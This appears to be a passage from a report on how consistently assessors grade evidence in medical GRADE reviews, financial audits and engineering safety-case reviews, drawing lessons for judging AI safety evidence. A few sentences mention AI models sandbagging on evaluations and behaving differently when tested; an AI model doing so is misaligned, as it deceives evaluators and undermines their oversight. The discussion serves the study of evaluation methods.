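| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 (trials only) | 0.20 (all ten outcomes) |

Agreement on precision was low everywhere. To judge precision, an assessor must decide whether the remaining uncertainty about an effect is large enough to change a medical decision, but for many outcomes nobody had set in advance what size of effect would matter. The judgment was easier when a *meta-analysis* had pooled the studies into one estimate with a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data.

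Two of Berkman's exercises compared the same two antidepressants, each using five trials with about 690 patients. For response to treatment, assessors saw a pooled estimate with a narrow interval, and 82% called the evidence precise. For nausea, they saw only the separate trials, without intervals, and split 45% to 55% on whether the evidence was precise.

Assessors in both studies also struggled with evidence that a treatment makes *no* difference. A large trial can show quite precisely that two drugs perform alike, but the guidance was written mainly for evidence that something works. Hartling and colleagues could not tell whether the same sample-size thresholds applied. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013), the journal article on the AHRQ study, lists this as one of three areas of particular concern, along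 with mixtures of trials and observational studies, and outcomes that different studies measured in different ways.

The 0.67 for risk of bias in trials is less impressive than it looks, because Berkman and colleagues had given assessors a quality rating for each trial. Every trial was rated "fair", and most assessors translated that into "medium" risk. Assessors also had ratings for the observational studies, but they did not know whether those ratings already accounted for the weaker study design, and agreement fell to 0.11. High agreement among assessors who work from the same summary may therefore show only that they accept the judgments in it.

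Assessors agreed well on directness in most columns, but both studies left out its hardest part, judging whether the findings would apply to other patients. Assessors considered whether the research they graded compared the treatments head to head and whether it measured the health outcome itself or a *surrogate*, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. Even with applicability left out, they split 55% to 45% on whether a trial that recorded suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts gave direct evidence about suicidality.

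In the bronchiolitis review, one assessor rated all the evidence as direct, while the other did so only 41% of the time. Hartling and colleagues suggest that teams could prevent such disputes by deciding at the start which outcomes are surrogates. They had treated pain as an outcome in its own right in the hip fracture review but as a surrogate for function in the rotator cuff review.

### Same scores, different grades

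Assessors who agreed on the domains could still disagree on the final grade. Based on Berkman and colleagues' published tables, two assessors chosen at random would give the same overall grade about 39% of the time. Pairs of colleagues from the same organisation gave the same grade 46% of the time before discussion. After each pair had discussed and settled its grades, agreement between pairs was still only 0.24.

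In the nausea exercise, pairs disagreed partly because they combined domain scores differently. Five of the 11 pairs reached the same domain scores: medium risk of bias, consistent, direct and imprecise. Three of them then graded the evidence moderate, one low and one insufficient. AHRQ let each research centre choose how to combine the scores, as long as it explained its reasoning. If all five pairs had used the same fixed rule, even a poor one, they would have reached the same grade.

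Hartling and colleagues found a similar disagreement at the bottom of the scale. Some assessors reserved "very low" for outcomes with no evidence and gave "low" to anything supported by at least one study. Disputes like these are about what the grades mean, and a written definition could settle many of them. AHRQ's program has since revised its guidance, in *Grading the strength of a body of evidence*.

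Experience did not clearly improve agreement. Assessors who had conducted more systematic reviews agreed more often in most of Berkman and colleagues' comparisons of domain scores, but less experienced assessors agreed more often on the overall grade. Few of these differences were statistically significant, and everyone in the study had some experience, so it provides little evidence about novices.

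### Checklists, and what they leave unsettled

*A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) splits GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down into 30 questions. Seven reviewers at the University of York, six of them without formal GRADE training or experience, tried the checklist on 29 meta-analyses of randomised trials. Two reviewers independently answered the questions for each meta-analysis, typically in about half an hour. Weighted kappa was above 0.60 on roughly 70% of the questions.

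Kappa for imprecision was exactly 1 for four of the five questions and 0.89 for the other, compared with about 0.2 for Hartling and colleagues' assessors on the same domain. Unlike in the earlier study, every body of evidence had a pooled estimate, and most of the questions had answers a reader could look up, such as the number of studies. Meader and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist doesn't settle how far to rate evidence down. The high kappas show that assessors can extract the same facts, but they might still judge those facts differently.

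Agreement varied most across the indirectness questions. Assessors agreed perfectly (kappa = 1) on whether the outcome was a surrogate and on whether the conclusions came from direct comparisons. Agreement was worse than chance on whether the patients studied were applicable to the target population and on whether the treatments were applicable to the target treatment.

Those two results are somewhat uncertain. Meader and colleagues do not report raw agreement, and if the assessors judged nearly all the populations applicable, a few disagreements would be enough to push kappa below zero. Meader and colleagues also suspect that the assessors were unsure what the target was. One member of the team had written a question for each meta-analysis, and the assessors could not discuss it with each other or with a specialist. If that suspicion is right, part of the disagreement came from the wording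 of the question rather than from how the assessors weighed the evidence.

Assessors agree well on the parts of indirectness they can look up, so it is too broad to say that they grade indirectness least consistently. They seem to agree least about *applicability*, which is whether a result from one group of people and one form of treatment holds for other people and other forms of it. Šuster and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, likewise describe indirectness as the criterion that needs the most judgment.

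Llewellyn and colleagues turned the checklist into a semi-automated tool in which a person answers the questions and a statistical model with preset weights combines the answers into a grade. Two people who used the tool separately on the York meta-analyses reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.79 for the overall grade and 0.69 for indirectness. They disagreed about applicability, but this had little effect on the result because the model's largest weight was on whether the outcome was a surrogate, and they agreed about that.

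The team then compared the tool with a long-standing member of the GRADE working group on 15 reviews of mental health treatments. The tool and the expert gave different overall grades in 12 of them, and weighted kappa was 0.11. After the team adjusted the model, the grades differed in seven cases and kappa rose to 0.35, with a confidence interval from around zero to 0.87. The team used the same 15 reviews to make the adjustments, so agreement on new reviews could be lower.

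In most of the remaining differences, the tool graded more harshly than the expert. It counted every small weakness towards the final grade, while the expert ignored any that seemed too minor to lower the grade by a level. It isn't obvious which approach is better, but two people using this tool could agree almost every time and still both differ from an expert.

### Why review teams report higher agreement about themselves

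Systematic review teams sometimes publish a kappa for their own GRADE ratings, and it can be much higher than the kappas from studies designed to measure agreement. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.85.

Part of the explanation is that members of one team have chosen the question together, read the same studies and often agreed on local rules. The electrolysis team, for example, set grades by counting problems, which removed the step where Berkman and colleagues' pairs had disagreed. A kappa from such a team estimates how well its members follow their shared rules. A reader who wants to know whether a different team would have reached the same grade needs a measure of agreement between teams, such as the one Berkman and colleagues reported.

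The evidence may also be easier to grade than the evidence in dedicated studies of agreement, whose designers tend to look for variety and difficulty. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, graded 42 systematic reviews and rated every one low or very low, so their assessors could in effect disagree only about which of those two grades to give.

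Selective reporting probably adds to the gap, since a team whose members agreed poorly has little reason to publish that. Only two of the reviews that Yarar and colleagues examined had formally tested agreement between reviewers with kappa. Some published figures are also doubtful. The electrolysis review reports both 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.91 for its screening of papers. The two could be equal only if the agreement expected by chance were zero, which is impossible when two people sort papers into "include" and "exclude" and agree on most of them.

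However, assessors on the same team do not always agree well. Hartling and colleagues also graded their own centre's reviews, without detailed rules of their own, and their kappas for the overall grade were 0.44 and 0.18.

Some reviewers doubt that grades from different teams are comparable. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* did not reuse the GRADE ratings in the reviews it summarised, because the original teams might have applied GRADE more or less strictly. Two members of its team regraded every outcome with one set of criteria.

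### What carries over to AI safety evidence

Applicability is likely to matter much more in AI than in medicine. Šuster and colleagues collected 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from Cochrane, a large producer of systematic reviews, and found that assessors rated evidence down for indirectness, or limited applicability, much less often than for risk of bias or imprecision. Medical trials often study the patients and outcomes that doctors care about, whereas most AI safety tests rely on proxies because nobody can run a trial whose outcome is a catastrophe.

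AI safety tests can be indirect evidence in several ways, much as medical studies can in GRADE. The test tasks may differ from real use, the model tested may lack the deployed version's tools or safeguards, and a test score is only a surrogate for harm. If the York results are a guide, assessors will readily agree that the score is a surrogate but disagree about whether the result would hold in deployment. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's Gemini safety case lowered their grade from moderate to weak confirmation when they judged whether the result would hold in deployment, and another team could reasonably have lowered it by more or less.

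Findings of "no difference" are hard to grade in AI safety too. Many AI safety claims are that a model *cannot* do something or *does not* behave in some way, so the supporting evidence is a failure to find an effect. Assessors need to know beforehand how large an undetected effect would be acceptable, and the medical assessors had no such threshold. AI safety assessors will also often face results from tests too dissimilar to pool sensibly, the kind of evidence on which medical assessors agreed least.

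Other parts of GRADE have no ready equivalent in AI safety. Random assignment gives medical assessors a common starting level, but AI assessors have no agreed reason to start a capability test at "high" or a red-team exercise at "low". To judge whether results are consistent, assessors need several studies of the same question, preferably by separate groups. A risk report may contain only one developer's tests of one model, and repeating them on a later version would not be a replication in the medical sense.

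Medical assessors could also rely on outcomes their field had already defined. The trials in Berkman and colleagues' exercises used established scales for depression and arthritis, and assessors still disagreed about what some of the results meant. AI developers often choose both the harm to measure and the test that represents it. Two assessors of a risk report may therefore have to agree on which outcome they are grading before they could apply GRADE's first step.

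## Do financial auditors agree on how much evidence is enough?

Financial auditors, unlike GRADE assessors, have a formula for how much evidence to collect. A company prepares its own accounts, and an outside auditor tests them and gives an opinion on whether they are free of *material misstatement*, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Two auditors who use the same inputs in the formula will test the same number of items. But auditors have to choose the inputs themselves, and reasonable choices can lead one auditor to test five times as many items as another.

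### "Sufficient appropriate" evidence

US and international standards both require auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States, defines the phrase in its standard *AS 1105*. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of misstatement is higher and less when the evidence is better, but collecting more of the same kind of evidence can't make up for its poor quality.

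"Sufficient" therefore has a narrower meaning in auditing than in the grades discussed so far, which judge how well the evidence supports the claim overall. The closest equivalent to a sufficiency grade is an auditor's judgment on the full phrase.

The PCAOB also gives auditors a rough ranking of sources. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from within the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than what they obtain indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. Under the same ranking, tests that an outside assessor runs on an AI model would count for more than results the developer provides.

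The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its international standards on audit evidence. It is taking comments until December 15, 2026 on the drafts in *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider it. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes to look for. Auditors would judge which of these matter in each case, as the list is explicitly not a checklist.

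Another IAASB proposal could make audit practice less consistent, although greater consistency is one of the board's aims. At present, auditors must test the figures in every material balance directly, even where they think the risk of misstatement is low. The IAASB proposes to drop this rule and let the testing depend on the assessed risk. Two auditors who assess the risk differently could then differ more in how much they test.

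### From risk to sample size

Auditors rarely check every item in a balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* requires an auditor who plans a sample to consider three main things. The first is *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error the balance could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong, after allowing for other errors. The second is the *allowable risk of incorrect acceptance*, the risk the auditor is willing to take of passing a balance that is wrong by more than that amount. The third is the number and size of the errors the auditor expects.

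*Monetary-unit sampling* turns these choices into a number of items to check. The handbook for US government auditors, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), still includes the method. Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor sets tolerable misstatement at $500,000. The auditor treats the balance as ten million separate dollars, picks some at random, and checks the invoice each one belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore 50 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 invoice.

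If $500,000 of the balance did not exist, a randomly chosen dollar would be sound with probability 0.95. The chance that *n* such dollars would all be sound is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at 59 dollars. A common approximation gives nearly the same answer:

*n* = *F* × balance / tolerable misstatement, where *F* = −ln(allowable risk)

For 95% confidence the allowable risk is 5% and *F* is about 3.0, so the auditor needs 3.0 × 20 = 60 items. For 80% confidence *F* is about 1.61, and the auditor needs about 32. Halving tolerable misstatement to $250,000 doubles both samples, to about 120 and 64. The number of invoices doesn't enter the formula, so a balance made up of 200,000 invoices needs the same sample size as one made up of 2,000. The formula assumes that the sample contains no errors, so an auditor who expects to find some needs a larger sample.

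The PCAOB gives an example with the same arithmetic, in which an auditor tests whether a company's staff follow a control, such as getting approval for payments. The auditor tolerates a failure rate of up to 5% and checks 60 items. The auditor may accept the control if no items fail, and may conclude that the risk is too high if two or more fail. The example does not cover exactly one failure. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one failure about 19% of the time. So after finding one failure, an auditor who allows a 10% risk of wrongly trusting the control would reject it, while one who allows 20% would accept it.

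### What the formula leaves to judgment

Auditors do not have to pick the allowable risk out of the air. The PCAOB describes a model that derives it from the auditor's other judgments:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing an error as large as the tolerable misstatement. IR is the risk that such an error arises, and CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it. AP is the risk that the auditor's other checks, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss it. TD, the allowable risk in the sampling formula, is the risk that the detailed sample misses it too. Solving the model for TD gives TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP).

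In the PCAOB's illustration, AR is 5% and IR is 100%. An auditor who gives no credit to the controls or the other checks assumes a 100% risk that each would miss such an error. TD is then 5%, and the $10 million balance needs 60 items. An auditor who puts each risk at 50% gets a TD of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 20% and needs 32 items. The table applies the sampling formula to other combinations of these risks, for the same balance and a tolerable misstatement of $500,000.

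| Risk that controls miss the error | Other checks miss it 30% of the time | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 items | 22 | 36 |
| 50% | 22 | 32 | 46 |
| 100% | 36 | 46 | 60 |

The sample size ranges from 12 to 60 items, although every auditor in the table accepts the same overall risk and uses the same formula. The PCAOB calls the percentages for the controls and the other checks "subjective" and cautions that the model leaves out some relevant factors.

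Auditors may set the sample size with a statistical formula or by professional judgment. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international sampling standard, allows either method. The PCAOB does too, but notes that a sample properly chosen by judgment will ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one.

Even two auditors who draw the same 60 invoices can reach different conclusions, because they have to decide what counts as an error. IAASA gives the example of a payment posted to the wrong customer's account. The total that customers owe is still right, so it may be wrong to count the mistake as an error when testing that total, but the mistake could matter a great deal when assessing the risk of fraud. Auditors also have to interpret samples that show some error, but not clearly too much. In another of the PCAOB's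 examples, tolerable misstatement is $50,000 and the sample points to a total error of $10,000, which the auditor can reasonably accept. An estimate close to $50,000 may be too risky to accept, and the PCAOB sets no cutoff between the two.

### Agreement between auditors

Researchers have studied agreement between auditors, which they usually call *consensus*, since the 1970s. Robert Ashton's 1974 study of internal-control ratings and Edward Joyce's 1976 study of audit planning are early examples. Researchers usually give many auditors the same invented cases and compare their judgments. Meixner and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether experienced auditors agree more in their internal-control judgments as inconclusive.

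Part of the reason may be that experience helps with only some of the causes of disagreement. Kerr (1989), in *Information Integration in Audit Planning*, asked students, senior auditors and audit managers to plan how much testing a client needed. The cases varied in the strength of the client's controls, the conditions inside the company, the results of the auditor's preliminary checks and the volatility of the client's market. Kerr then split the agreement between participants into three parts:

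- whether they gave each fact the same weight
- whether each of them applied their own weights consistently from case to case
- whether they agreed on how facts interact, for example on whether weak controls matter more when the preliminary checks also look odd

More experienced participants agreed more on the weights, but experience made no significant difference to consistency or to agreement about interactions. Auditors therefore seem to learn from practice which facts matter, without becoming much more consistent in applying that knowledge. If the same is true of AI assessors, a shared list of priorities would remove some of their disagreement, but not the part that comes from each assessor's own inconsistency.

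Kerr measured agreement by the correlation between participants' judgments and by the average gap between them. Two auditors' judgments can correlate perfectly even if one always plans twice as many hours as the other, because correlation doesn't measure differences in leniency.

Meixner and colleagues suspected that apparent effects of experience were really effects of working for the same manager. In their experiment with staff of a single state auditor's office, agreement rose with the time staff had worked under the same audit manager, but not with their time at the office. Staff may have learned good judgment from their managers, or only what their managers would accept. Staff under one manager could agree with each other yet grade differently from staff under another, as can happen with GRADE review teams.

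Other experiments show that the amount of evidence auditors collect depends partly on factors unrelated to the accounts. *Audit evidence, technology, and judgement* (Barr-Pulliam, Calvin and colleagues, 2023) reviews several of them. Bennett and Hatfield gave 123 audit professionals, all managers or above, a case in which a client had tried to fix weaknesses in its controls. When the deadline pressure came from their own firm, participants tested fewer items and tolerated more errors. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 138 master's students standing in for junior auditors collected less evidence when collecting more would have meant facing the client's management in person. Being able to use email reduced this effect.

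Kuselias and colleagues found that 56 US auditors asked for and reviewed less evidence after seeing social media posts of their peers enjoying themselves. None of these experiments measured agreement directly. But if a deadline changes how much evidence an auditor thinks is enough, two auditors with different deadlines will probably disagree more than their views of the client alone would explain. AI assessors often work to a release date, so studies of their agreement should record how much time each assessor had.

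### Groups and individuals

Firms could reduce disagreement by having auditors decide together. *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment* (Chung, 1997) compared groups with individuals on a *going-concern* judgment (whether a company is likely to stay in business). Groups agreed with each other more than individuals did and were more conservative. They also picked out more of the warning signs and more of the facts that counted against those signs, but they were no better at weighing the facts.

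Groups were also more accurate than individuals in a separate task, an audit of an inventory balance, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This is useful because few studies of agreement also check whether the judgments are right. But it doesn't show that discussion was responsible for the groups' advantage. Averaging independent judgments also raises agreement, and three people's lists of warning signs can be merged without the people ever meeting. When Mustafa and colleagues tested discussion in GRADE, it added nothing to reliability.

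Chung also tested a popular way of improving judgment, asking people to explain why their first answer might be wrong. This improved inaccurate answers but made accurate ones worse. Requiring assessors to argue against every grade they give may therefore make some good grades less accurate.

Discussion can also change who decides. Kent, Arnold and Schmee (2003), in *The Effect of "Team" Versus "Group" Audit Format Characteristics on Risk Assessments*, recruited 124 auditors from 30 local US firms and formed 31 groups, each with a partner, a manager, a senior and a junior staff member who already knew each other. Each participant read three cases, on a bad-debt provision, the value of an inventory and the reclassification of an account. They then stated how confident they would need to be in the client's figure, from 0 to 100%, to accept it without further work, which is close to a direct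 measure of where they set the threshold for enough evidence.

Fifteen of the groups then discussed the cases until they reached consensus. The other sixteen exchanged written answers with reasons and did not have to agree. Partners' final answers moved more towards the views of their staff after discussion than after the written exchange. Kent and colleagues cite earlier research in which junior staff accepted more risk than partners did. If that holds generally, discussion could lead groups to accept less evidence, whereas Chung's groups became more cautious. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the make-up of the groups differed. Together they suggest that how much evidence a panel requires depends on who sits on it and how its members communicate.

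### Auditors and inspectors

Public inspectors check whether auditors gathered enough evidence in real audits. In 2022, Australia's securities regulator reviewed key areas of audits by the country's six largest firms and found that the auditors had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence in 32% of those areas, according to *The effects of prevalence induced concept change on audit scepticism judgements* (Richins, Trotman and Yang, 2024). The paper reports similarly high rates in the United States and the United Kingdom, and says that rates have stayed roughly constant for years.

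If the auditors considered their evidence sufficient in every area, they and the inspectors agreed on 68% of areas, with a kappa of 0 because the auditors' grades never varied. But 68% isn't an estimate of how often two auditors would agree on an ordinary audit, because inspectors don't choose audits at random and may be good at finding weak ones. Inspectors also know that someone else in the profession has already passed the work, and their job is to look for faults in it.

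Audit firms have argued that many of these findings are mistaken. Inspectors judge complex decisions after the fact, when hindsight can make a problem look more obvious than it was. Another explanation is that auditors and inspectors may reasonably want different amounts of evidence because they have different knowledge, experience and incentives. For example, unlike inspectors, auditors have to pay for extra testing out of a limited budget.

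Richins and colleagues point out that these explanations could account for a high rate of criticism but not a flat one, because the rate should fall if audits are improving. They suggest that as audits get better, inspectors raise their standards without noticing. The idea comes from psychology experiments by Levari and colleagues, who showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change and paid them to stay consistent.

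Richins and colleagues gave practising auditors 100 short fictional descriptions of audit work, one at a time, and asked whether the auditor in each had been sceptical enough. Some participants saw an even mix of high, medium and low scepticism throughout. Others saw gradually fewer low-scepticism cases, and they became more likely to judge a given level of scepticism insufficient.

The result shows that auditors' thresholds can drift, but it is only indirect evidence about inspectors. The participants were auditors standing in for inspectors, and they made quick judgments about single paragraphs rather than whole files. The explanation also assumes that audits have improved. Some of the evidence for that comes from the chairs of company audit committees, all of whom rated their own auditors above average or excellent. These chairs see the audit closely, but they also help choose the auditor,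 so their ratings are weak evidence against an inspector's finding. Regulators could test the competing explanations better by having two inspectors grade the same files independently, with some old files mixed in to detect drift.

Drift in grading standards would be a particular problem for assessors who grade an AI developer's reports year after year. If the reports improve but the grades do not, the developer may wrongly conclude that its extra work achieved nothing. It may also miss a decline in its reports if the grades stay the same.

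### Applying audit sampling to AI

AI assessors could set the tolerable failure rate and the allowable risk before anyone runs a test, as auditors do, and write down each judgment separately. The two assessors of the hospital's record-keeping agent had 300 tests without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 300 tests would all pass about 74% of the time. The assessor who accepted the claim relied on an earlier version's good record. In the audit model, that record is another check with its own chance of missing the problem.

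To bring her overall risk down to 5%, she would need to put that chance at no more than 0.05 / 0.74, or about 7%. Her colleague might put it at 50% because the new version could behave differently. They would still disagree, but only about one number, and they could look for evidence about it.

Two other audit rules would settle choices on which AI assessors might otherwise differ. If an auditor can't test a selected item, for example because of missing paperwork, IAASA requires the auditor to count it as an error unless a suitable alternative check is possible. An AI assessor could treat test runs that crash or produce unreadable logs in the same way. Auditors must also assume that the errors they find in a sample represent others they did not find. They may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, after extra work to confirm it. Under the same rule, a developer could not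 remove failures found in a test from the count just by fixing them.

The sampling formula carries over less well, because it depends on a fixed list of transactions that the auditor can sample at random. Nobody has a list of all the situations an AI system will meet. Developers write most test tasks themselves, so 60 clean results show little about situations they did not think of. Auditors face a version of this problem when a company leaves transactions out of its books. The PCAOB warns that no sample of recorded items will reveal the missing ones, and tells auditors to sample from another source that would include them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. AI assessors often have no other source that would include the situations developers missed.

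Other auditing assumptions also fail for AI. An invoice for $1,000 can overstate the accounts by at most $1,000, but the harm from a single AI failure has no such limit. Attackers search for the inputs that make an AI system fail, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that it will withstand attack. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas past invoices do not change when an auditor examines them. The PCAOB cautions auditors about a similar problem with staff, who may carry out a procedure differently while someone watches.

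The formula works best on records of what an AI system has already done. If the hospital's agent completed 40,000 tasks last month, an assessor can sample at random from that fixed list. If a sample of 60 contained no wrong deletions, it would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent wrongly deleted records in fewer than 5% of that month's tasks. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks with no wrong deletions, and the result still would not cover next month's tasks or a new version of the model.

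## Do engineers reviewing the same safety case find the same flaws?

The people who assess a safety case, usually called its *reviewers* by engineers, have to find its flaws by reading the argument. Unlike auditors, who can sample a company's records, they have no list of flaws to sample from. Two careful reviewers can find quite different flaws and may still agree on whether the case is good enough.

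### How engineers review a safety case

A thorough review has five steps. To illustrate them with the hospital's record-keeping agent, suppose the developer now has 3,000 clean tests instead of 300 and has written a safety case based on them.

The reviewer first checks the claim that the agent wrongly deletes a record in fewer than one task in a thousand. The reviewer needs to know which version of the agent the claim covers, and whether removing a duplicate record that holds one extra note counts as a wrong deletion.

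Next, the reviewer checks each inference. The developer supports the main claim with two smaller ones, that the agent passed all the tests and that the test tasks resemble the hospital's real ones. The reviewer asks whether these would establish the main claim if both were true. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a method called iTest, which has four questions for each inference. They cover the inference's form, the truth of its premises, the soundness of its reasoning, and whether all this is enough to accept the conclusion.

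The third step is to weigh the evidence, for instance by reading the test logs and finding out who wrote the tasks. The same evidence can support one claim well and another badly, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The 3,000 tests, for example, would not help show that the agent keeps records confidential.

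The reviewer then lists *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true. One defeater here is that no test involved two patients with the same name. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's Gemini safety case raised one when they objected that the model might be sandbagging. The developer can answer a defeater with more argument or evidence. Finally, the reviewer decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

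Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with boxes for claims and evidence and arrows for the inferences between them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) includes a review process that Tim Kelly, one of the notation's main developers, published in 2007.

The first four steps produce a list of flaws and doubts, and the last produces a verdict. Two reviewers can agree on the flaws but not the verdict, or on the verdict but not the flaws. Both might notice that the tests left out patients with the same name, but only one might think the hospital's nightly backups make this tolerable. Or both might reject the case, one because the tests left out those patients and the other because some logs are missing. A study that recorded only verdicts would count the second pair as agreeing, although each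 had missed the other's reason.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, compared the flaws two reviewers found in the same three published safety cases. The reviewers, both members of the team, read the cases independently and marked all the reasoning they thought was faulty. They then met and agreed on which of their comments described real fallacies.

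Two of the cases came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all of the organisation's airspace. The third was an argument that the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. For the EUROCONTROL cases, the reviewers read only the GSN diagrams.

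| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Flaws marked by A | Flaws marked by B | Marked by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only 14% of the flaws in the first case and 29% of those in the second were marked by both reviewers. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more fallacies and did not design the study to test consistency, but they call the disparity in the first case significant.

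The most common flaw in the vertical separation case was evidence that did not bear on the claim it was meant to support. For example, the case included four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crew's training was valid. Three of them were only that some aspect of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the design was valid.

The reviewers also disagreed about which passages were ambiguous or misleading. Each marked two in this case, with no overlap. They agreed more on the whole-airspace case, where B marked both of the passages A had marked, plus four more. Both also noticed that the safety argument in that case covered each region separately, but not what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

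The reviewers eventually agreed on which comments described real fallacies. This suggests that their lists differed mainly because they noticed different things, not because they disagreed about logic. But B may sometimes have deferred to A, who had more experience with logic and argumentation.

In the comment they withdrew, Reviewer A had marked a passage as "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by pointing out that nobody has evidence against it. Greenwell and colleagues don't count this as a fallacy if someone has searched thoroughly enough for such evidence. A developer who argues that a safeguard is secure because red-teamers found no way past it is making this kind of argument, and reviewers may well disagree about whether the red-teamers searched thoroughly enough.

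The study can't show how well reviewers agree in general, because it had only two, both from one research team. It also can't show whether diagrams make flaws easier to find. The reviewers found 43 flaws in 11 pages of diagrams and two in 22 pages of prose, but the prose case may have been better argued, or its flaws may have been harder to see.

### Estimating the flaws that both reviewers missed

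If two reviewers find mostly different flaws, there are probably others that neither has found. One way to estimate how many is *capture–recapture*, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Reviewers can use the same reasoning. Suppose a safety case has *N* flaws, the first reviewer finds *a* of them, the second finds *b*, and both find *m*. If the reviewers work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the first reviewer should have found about the same share of the second reviewer's flaws as of all flaws:

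*m* / *b* = *a* / *N*, so *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

For the vertical separation case, this gives 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5, or about 68 flaws. The reviewers found 29, so about 39 would remain.

That estimate is unreliable because the two reviewers marked repeated flaws differently. The safety case used one faulty inference many times. Reviewer B marked it every time, while Reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest. The published counts imply that the inference appeared 15 times and that A marked it four times, and those four marks are the only ones the two lists share.

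The table shows what happens to the results if the repeats are counted differently.

| Treatment of the repeated inference | A | B | Both | Total | Share found by both | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 14% | 68 |
| As if A had marked every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 52% | 31 |
| All repeats count as one flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 7% | 48 |

If A had kept marking repeats, the method would have given an estimate of only about two missed flaws, although neither reviewer would have understood the safety case any differently. The last row is arguably the fairest comparison, but its estimate is based on only one flaw that both reviewers found. If B had noticed one more of the flaws on A's list, the estimate would have fallen from 48 to 30.

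The method has other weaknesses here. Some flaws are easier to spot than others, and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Reviewers with different expertise tend to look for different things, which has the opposite effect. In the vertical separation case, Reviewer A marked several kinds of flaw that B never marked. The method also treats every mark as a real flaw.

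Not counting repeats, reviewer B missed 11 flaws that A found in the vertical separation case, and A missed three that B found. A developer who had hired only B would not have heard about most of the distinct flaws.

Kappa can't measure agreement on lists like these, because calculating it requires the number of items that both reviewers left unmarked, and nobody can count the flaws that neither reviewer thought of. Researchers can instead report the share of all marked flaws that both reviewers marked, as in the table, provided they first define what counts as one flaw. They could also ask each reviewer for a yes or no on every inference in the argument. They could then calculate kappa, because the list of items would be fixed, but they would miss problems that don't belong to any one inference, such as a hazard the developer never considered.

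Reviewers may also give the same problem different names. Greenwell and colleagues first tried sorting fallacies by whether the premises were irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient, but found that some fallacies could fit more than one group. They instead sorted 33 fallacies into eight groups by the kind of argument in which each tends to appear. A shared list like this should make it easier to tell whether two reviewers have found the same flaw.

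### From flaws to a verdict

Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers agreed that the Opalinus Clay case was the most compelling of the three, although one had marked three flaws in it and the other none. Reviewers can apparently share an overall impression of an argument while disagreeing about its details. These reviewers didn't judge whether any of the systems was safe or any of the cases was good enough to accept.

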